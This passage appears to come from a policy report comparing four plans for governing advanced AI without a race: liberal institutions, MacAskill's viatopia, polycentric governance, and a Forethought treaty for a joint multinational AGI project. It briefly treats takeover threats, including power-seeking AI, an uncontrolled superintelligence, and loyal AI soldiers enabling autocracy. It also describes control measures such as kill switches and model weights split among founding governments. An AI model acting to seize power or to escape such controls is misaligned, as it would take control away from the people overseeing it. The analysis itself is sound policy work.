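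Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan relies on several things going right. China would have to stand by while the United States built superintelligence. The United States would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its terms, or overthrow the Chinese government without unbearable losses. An American administration would also have to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the present one cares much about alignment. Each attempt to get ahead could make a rival more likely to race or attack, so rushing to win carries the same three dangers as any other way of racing.

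Even a complete American victory in the AI race might not protect what its supporters value. Aschenbrenner wanted America to win partly because superintelligence could make a totalitarian regime permanent, but Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

Countries can make a loss of control less likely without trusting each other much. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have threatened Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that a country which learned how to align AI would have a similar reason to share the method with its rivals. Sharing it would leave the rivals independent and make their mistakes less dangerous to each other, but they would still have as much reason to fear losing the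 race.

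## Plans for keeping moral disagreement alive without a race

Four proposals describe how people might keep disagreeing about values without an AI race. Goldstein and Salib would rely on markets and democracy. MacAskill would aim for a safe intermediate state, which he calls viatopia, and let people decide where to go from there. A group of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, would let many communities govern AI by their own norms. Forethought has drafted a treaty under which several states would build AGI together.

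The table shows which channels of rivalry each plan would keep open, and what would stop a takeover or a race.

| Plan | Channels that survive | What stops a takeover | What stops a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal institutions | Exit, example and competition for legitimacy; voters and courts add pressure from within | Elections, separated powers, widely spread ownership | Liability, taxes and regulation, but only inside each country |
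| Viatopia | Depends on the version; all rely on open debate | Structures that are hard to overturn | An ability to coordinate, by means not yet specified |
| Polycentric governance | Emulation, exit and example, between communities | No single centre decides everything | Nothing of its own |
| Shared control by states | Exit and example, mostly between allied democracies | Special majorities, kill switches, divided model weights | A ban on rival projects, backed by trade penalties |

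### Markets, votes and courts

Goldstein and Salib expect liberal institutions to cope with AI much as they coped with industrialization. Karl Marx saw factory owners accumulating wealth and pushing wages down, and he predicted a crisis that only a new kind of society could resolve. He didn't foresee welfare states or the breaking up of monopolies. Goldstein and Salib think many people who fear permanent disaster from AI are making the same mistake. They picture a far future in which humans and AIs live on many planets, some of them almost independent, under federations that impose fewer rules the more planets they include. In such a world, people could still leave one society for another, and there would still be societies that lived differently.

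But the history of the welfare state supports their plan less than they think. Norway already had elections and independent courts when its parliament voted down the eight-hour day, and it passed the law only after the Russian Revolution frightened employers. If foreign rivals helped produce the reforms that proved Marx wrong, those reforms aren't evidence of what liberal institutions would achieve without rivals.

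Goldstein and Salib's discussion of takeovers draws on selectorate theory, which explains a government's policies by the number of supporters its leader needs. A ruler who needs the support of a thousand generals and officials can divide $100 million among them and give each $100,000. A leader who needs half a million voters could give each only $200 from the same budget, and would probably win more of them over by building a hospital. Democratic leaders therefore provide public goods for selfish reasons, and Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this to change in the far future.

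The same theory predicts trouble wherever a leader depends on very few people. On Forethought's podcast, Goldstein and Salib discussed how loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive by letting a ruler govern without human supporters. A democracy would have to keep its own leaders from acquiring such a force while competing with countries whose leaders already had one.

They also suggest ways to stop people from winning elections by manufacturing AI voters. A constitution could deny the vote to AIs that only carry out an owner's wishes, cap AIs' total share of the vote, or require new AIs' politics to vary at random. Another option they give is building basic liberal values into each new AI. That would protect elections by deciding in advance what many voters believe, which MacAskill lists as one way to make a regime permanent.

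The plan does much less to prevent a race, which Goldstein and Salib mention only in passing. Economists would call the danger from reckless AI development an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the deal. Liberal governments usually deal with externalities by making whoever causes the harm pay, through lawsuits or taxes such as a carbon tax. Goldstein and Salib argue that externalities are almost always local, like the risk of a car crash. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be an exception because it could kill everyone, leaving nobody to sue its makers. A government can tax and regulate only the companies within its reach, so American rules would not slow a laboratory in China.

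Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, had already defended long-term liberalism by arguing that liberals who value freedom should also care about the freedom of people in the distant future. Goldstein and Salib instead judge institutions mainly by how well people fare under them, which is why they can say that lock-in may not matter much. Schmidt's view supports a stronger objection to a hegemon, because a population can be prosperous and still have no way to change its laws.

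### A waystation and a long reflection

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes a stage from which society is likely to reach one of the best futures open to it. Society can aim for this stage without knowing what that future looks like, just as lost hikers can sensibly climb to higher ground without knowing where to go. He rejects designing a utopia because later generations have found most earlier utopias appalling. He also thinks solving the most urgent problems one at a time isn't enough, since superintelligence will raise many at once and people will need a way to rank them. For example, they will have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down so that they can become wiser first.

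MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. People should also be able and willing to reflect on their values, in debates that better arguments tend to win. One version of viatopia is the long reflection, which MacAskill has promoted with the philosopher Toby Ord. Humanity would first make itself safe, then spend perhaps centuries working out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems.

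Two items on the list are in tension. MacAskill wants to keep a wide variety of futures possible, but he also wants the structures of a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. People who came to think those structures were unjust would find it impossible, or at least very hard, to replace them.

Goldstein and Salib call such proposals "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that they sound liberal but could require illiberal rule in practice. They argue that for a society to finish the long reflection before growth transforms it, somebody would have to hold back even modest growth for generations, perhaps by banning AI development and space settlement. At 3 percent a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries. Liberal societies already debate values while they grow, so if the long reflection allowed growth to continue, Goldstein and Salib can't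 see what the proposal would add.

A third possibility is to let a superintelligent AI do the reflecting, which might take it an hour. Forcing society to obey its conclusions would be illiberal. The AI could instead argue for them in public like anybody else, but Goldstein and Salib suspect it might persuade few people.

Goldstein and Salib's objection to viatopia in general concerns MacAskill's formal definition, which requires a society's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. Suppose a small, well-meaning group could seize power permanently, with a 20 percent chance of reaching a society worth 50 percent of the best outcome, while ordinary liberal politics would certainly reach one worth 45 percent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 percent (0.2 × 50), but it is the only strategy with any chance of reaching a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure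 which strategy MacAskill's view recommends.

MacAskill's essay came out seven months before Goldstein and Salib's paper, so it doesn't answer them directly, but it allows for a reply. Defining viatopia doesn't commit anyone to maximising the chance of reaching it. Someone can use the idea to decide what to work on and still choose the strategy with the higher expected value, which here is the liberal one. MacAskill also treats the long reflection as only one possible viatopia, so an objection to halting growth doesn't apply to every viatopia. Goldstein and Salib themselves list several of his practical proposals that they consider liberal, such as guarding against AI-enabled coups and giving citizens superintelligent advisers.

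The reply is weakest on enforcement. A society with very little risk of catastrophe has presumably already ended the AI race, and the essay doesn't explain who would end it. Hanson's complaint about the long reflection still applies to any version that needs a world authority, since an authority able to make everyone wait could also lock in everyone's values.

### Many communities, many norms

MacAskill hopes that better arguments will win, but Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) plan for a world in which no argument wins everywhere. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", their name for the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which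 mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry.

As evidence, Leibo and colleagues point to disagreements that persist even among educated and well-informed people. Fairness can mean equal shares, or shares according to need, effort or rank, and each meaning leads to different economic arrangements. People with such different views still live together through traffic laws, courts, negotiation and habits of compromise. They may obey a ruling because they respect the court, because it suits them, or because they have no choice. Leibo and colleagues' example of people having no choice is the federal enforcement of school desegregation after *Brown*.

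Leibo and colleagues want AI to fit into this patchwork. An AI system would follow the norms of the setting it works in, communities could adapt it to their own standards, and it would keep adjusting as those standards changed. Its governance would be polycentric, meaning that many overlapping authorities would each make some of the rules. For an AI tutor, these might be the school, the parents, the teaching profession and a national regulator. Leibo and colleagues draw on the work of Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who made the fishers of Alanya a well-known example of people governing a shared resource without a ruler.

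This plan preserves more variety than the other three. Communities could watch how their neighbours' rules worked and copy the ones they liked, under conditions close to those that made Dutch toleration persuasive. The plan would also provide the many separate cultures whose loss Hanson regrets, though without the wars and famines that he thinks eliminated the bad ones.

But variety between communities doesn't guarantee freedom within them. A majority in one place could adapt its AI to enforce conformity, which Mill feared in Europe even if its states stayed separate. The segregated South had strong local norms, and Black Southerners needed outside help to change them. Leibo and colleagues accept that plural societies rely on some widely shared limits, such as the condemnation of war crimes, which they regard as products of history rather than timeless truths. Somebody still has to decide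 which local norms violate those limits and have the power to stop them.

The plan is also vague about the largest dangers. Leibo and colleagues treat an AI that seeks power as one case of the general problem of concentrated power, along with ambitious people and groups of people and AIs. Spreading authority widely makes a takeover harder at the start, but wouldn't stop one centre from outgrowing the others, as Davidson thinks a country might. On the risk of a race, Leibo and colleagues argue that AI systems that offend local norms could cause unrest and a political backlash, disrupting the careful global cooperation that advanced AI will require. Their approach might make that cooperation easier, but doesn't create it.

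### If people do converge

Leibo and colleagues think people should study whether values converge instead of assuming it. The answer greatly affects how valuable rivalry is. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if most powerful people, under good conditions, came to recognise the correct moral view and wanted to act on it, even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing an excellent world. A surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this.

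If those readers are right, premise 4 is much weaker, and rivals would be useful mainly for protecting the conditions in which people can reflect. Polycentric institutions would be largely unnecessary, but they would do limited harm, since communities that reached the same conclusions would adopt the same rules. If an institution were designed for agreement and agreement never came, it would have to impose one group's values on the rest. This is a good reason to plan for disagreement, although people living under the worst local rules would then have to wait for their neighbours to change their minds.

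MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people's moral views will converge. People today agree about the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of both, a person who wants a life of pure bliss and a person who wants to satisfy complicated preferences will want very different things. People's views may also be close now because nobody has reflected very much yet. Two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

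Some existing agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of federal pressure. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Such agreement does not support Huemer's argument from convergence.

Superintelligent advisers might help less than one would expect. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to pursue it, not whether to abandon it. People could choose AI advisers the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suspect that if there is a correct morality, most people would find it strange, and many who learned what it required would not want to follow it.

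### Trading between moral views

People who never agree may still be able to make a moral trade, an exchange in which at least one side is trying to make the world better by its own standards. For example, someone who cares about recycling might agree to stop littering if a neighbour who hates litter agrees to recycle.

Forethought gives a much larger example, to which this report adds some invented numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies to settle. A majority with fairly ordinary values controls 90 percent of every galaxy, and a minority of utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible anywhere, controls 10 percent. On a scale from 0 to 100, the majority gives 95 points to having the whole Milky Way arranged as it likes and spreads the other 5 evenly over the remaining galaxies. The minority values all galaxies equally, at a tenth of a point each.

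| Arrangement | Majority's score | Minority's score |
|---|---|---|
| Each group keeps its share of every galaxy | 90 | 10 |
| The majority gets the Milky Way and the minority gets the rest | 95 | 99.9 |
| The majority gets the Milky Way and half of the rest | 97.5 | about 50 |
| The majority takes everything | 100 | 0 |

Both groups prefer either of the middle two arrangements to keeping their original shares, and neither has to change its mind. Which of the two they settle on depends on how well each side bargains. But the majority would do best by taking everything, so the minority gets a deal only if its original share is secure. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority could vote to ban whatever a minority values most. Elections alone therefore don't protect moral trade, and a liberal constitution would also need rights that the majority can't remove.

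Trade works badly when two groups want to use the same thing in incompatible ways. Two religions that each want every galaxy to worship their own god have little to exchange. Goldstein and Salib answer that the number of galaxies they can reach isn't fixed. One group might specialise in spacecraft engines and the other in computing, and both would gain by expanding sooner, because each year of delay puts more of the universe permanently out of reach. This is a good reason for hostile groups to cooperate in acquiring resources, although each would still think the other was wasting its share.

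Threats are a worse problem, because they let one group exploit another's concern for others. A group that cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over some of their resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, a few threats that were carried out could outweigh all the gains from trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't convinced that everyone would accept a legal system that could prevent such threats, or that it would last.

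Trade has an advantage over every channel of rivalry because it can help beings that can't fight for themselves. Most past victims of injustice won by protesting, striking or persuading. Chickens can do none of these, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Designers might also make digital minds that never complain. A minority that cared about such beings could pay the majority to treat them better, which might cost little in a very rich world. This deal would be impossible under a dictator who owned everything, because the minority would have nothing to pay with.

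### Several states, one project

Shared control would give several governments a secure share in advanced AI, so that each had something to bargain with. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its model on the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone in the early 1960s, the paper explains, but chose a joint project to win over developing countries that the Soviet Union was also courting. Competition for legitimacy therefore helped create an international institution. After the Cold War, the American government had less reason to impress other countries and Intelsat was losing business to competitors. It became a private company in 2001.

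Under the interim agreement of 1964, the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 points from other members. For some of these, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it for good. They accepted these terms partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent.

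Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively adapts this arrangement. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, the other founders 15 percent between them, and countries that obeyed the rules 10 percent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no votes.

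Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions, including what values the AI should have and when to release it. Those decisions would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

The voting rule may protect the allies less than it appears to. If every share carried a vote, the United States, with 52 percent, would need almost 15 more points to reach two-thirds. But if companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 67.5 percent of those votes (52/77), just over two-thirds. The allies would then depend entirely on the rule about six founders, which the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out.

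Forethought's plan supplements votes with physical and technical controls. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to kill switches for them. If engineers can make it work, the model's weights would also be encrypted and divided up so that using them required the consent of six founders. These controls resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, except that everyone would agree to them beforehand. They would be most useful before the project succeeded, because a government that had already used AGI to design a replacement might no longer need the original.

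Exit is the weakest part of the plan. The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, and a country that left would still be subject to the main rule. Any country that trained a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without permission would lose its good standing, and with it all AI-related trade. Individuals could still move between member countries, but they would find the same AI, with the same values, in each.

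The treaty would be temporary, like the agreement of 1964, and members would replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But if MacAskill is right that AI could produce a century of progress in less than a decade, five years might be long enough for the United States to outgrow its partners. Forethought acknowledges that a country growing more dominant might be less willing to trade away its later influence. It also assumes that a coalition of democracies is unlikely to become a dictatorship, since each member would demand safeguards against the others. That assumption seems weaker now that Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States, which would hold 52 percent, as a liberal democracy.

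The project would end the race among its members, who would stop training advanced models outside it. With no close competitor, it could pause for a few months when its AI became dangerous. But to get far enough ahead, it would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so AGI might arrive sooner. China could buy a share but could not be a founder. If China refused, it would be racing against a larger and faster bloc. Forethought accepts that a project led by the United Nations would be more likely to include China, but considers it less feasible and more prone to deadlock in the Security Council.

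### The power to say no

Of the four plans, only Forethought's project has a definite way to stop a race, which is to forbid anyone else to build advanced AI. The other three would need something similar. Liberal states would have to restrain foreign developers, someone would have to hold back people who grew tired of waiting during a long reflection, and a patchwork of communities would have to stop any member from building something that could kill the rest. Whoever did this would need to know what people were building and be able to make them stop.

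That power could be fairly narrow at first. The largest training runs need huge data centres that satellites can see, and an inspector can count chips without reading private messages. But developers keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. If that amount halved every year, a model that took 10²⁷ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in ten years. Inspectors would then have to monitor computers a thousand times smaller, owned by many more people, and the information they collected would be just as useful for finding a government's critics.

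Some dissent would also be about AI itself. A religious community might want an AI that shared its faith, or a country might think the approved model was biased against it. Under a monopoly, they would need permission from the authority whose values they rejected. The project could let communities adapt its model, as Leibo and colleagues recommend, but it would still decide how far they could go.

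One partial answer is to make AI easy to stop and hard to use. If any founding government could shut down the data centres by itself, but unlocking the model required six of them, no single government could turn the project's AI against its opponents. This restrains the project but not an outsider racing against it. A rule designed to protect minorities also makes it difficult to take the quick, united action needed to stop an outsider.

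Baruch and Gromyko's 1946 dispute over the veto was about the same problem. A veto protects both a country that merely disagrees with the majority and one that is secretly building a weapon.
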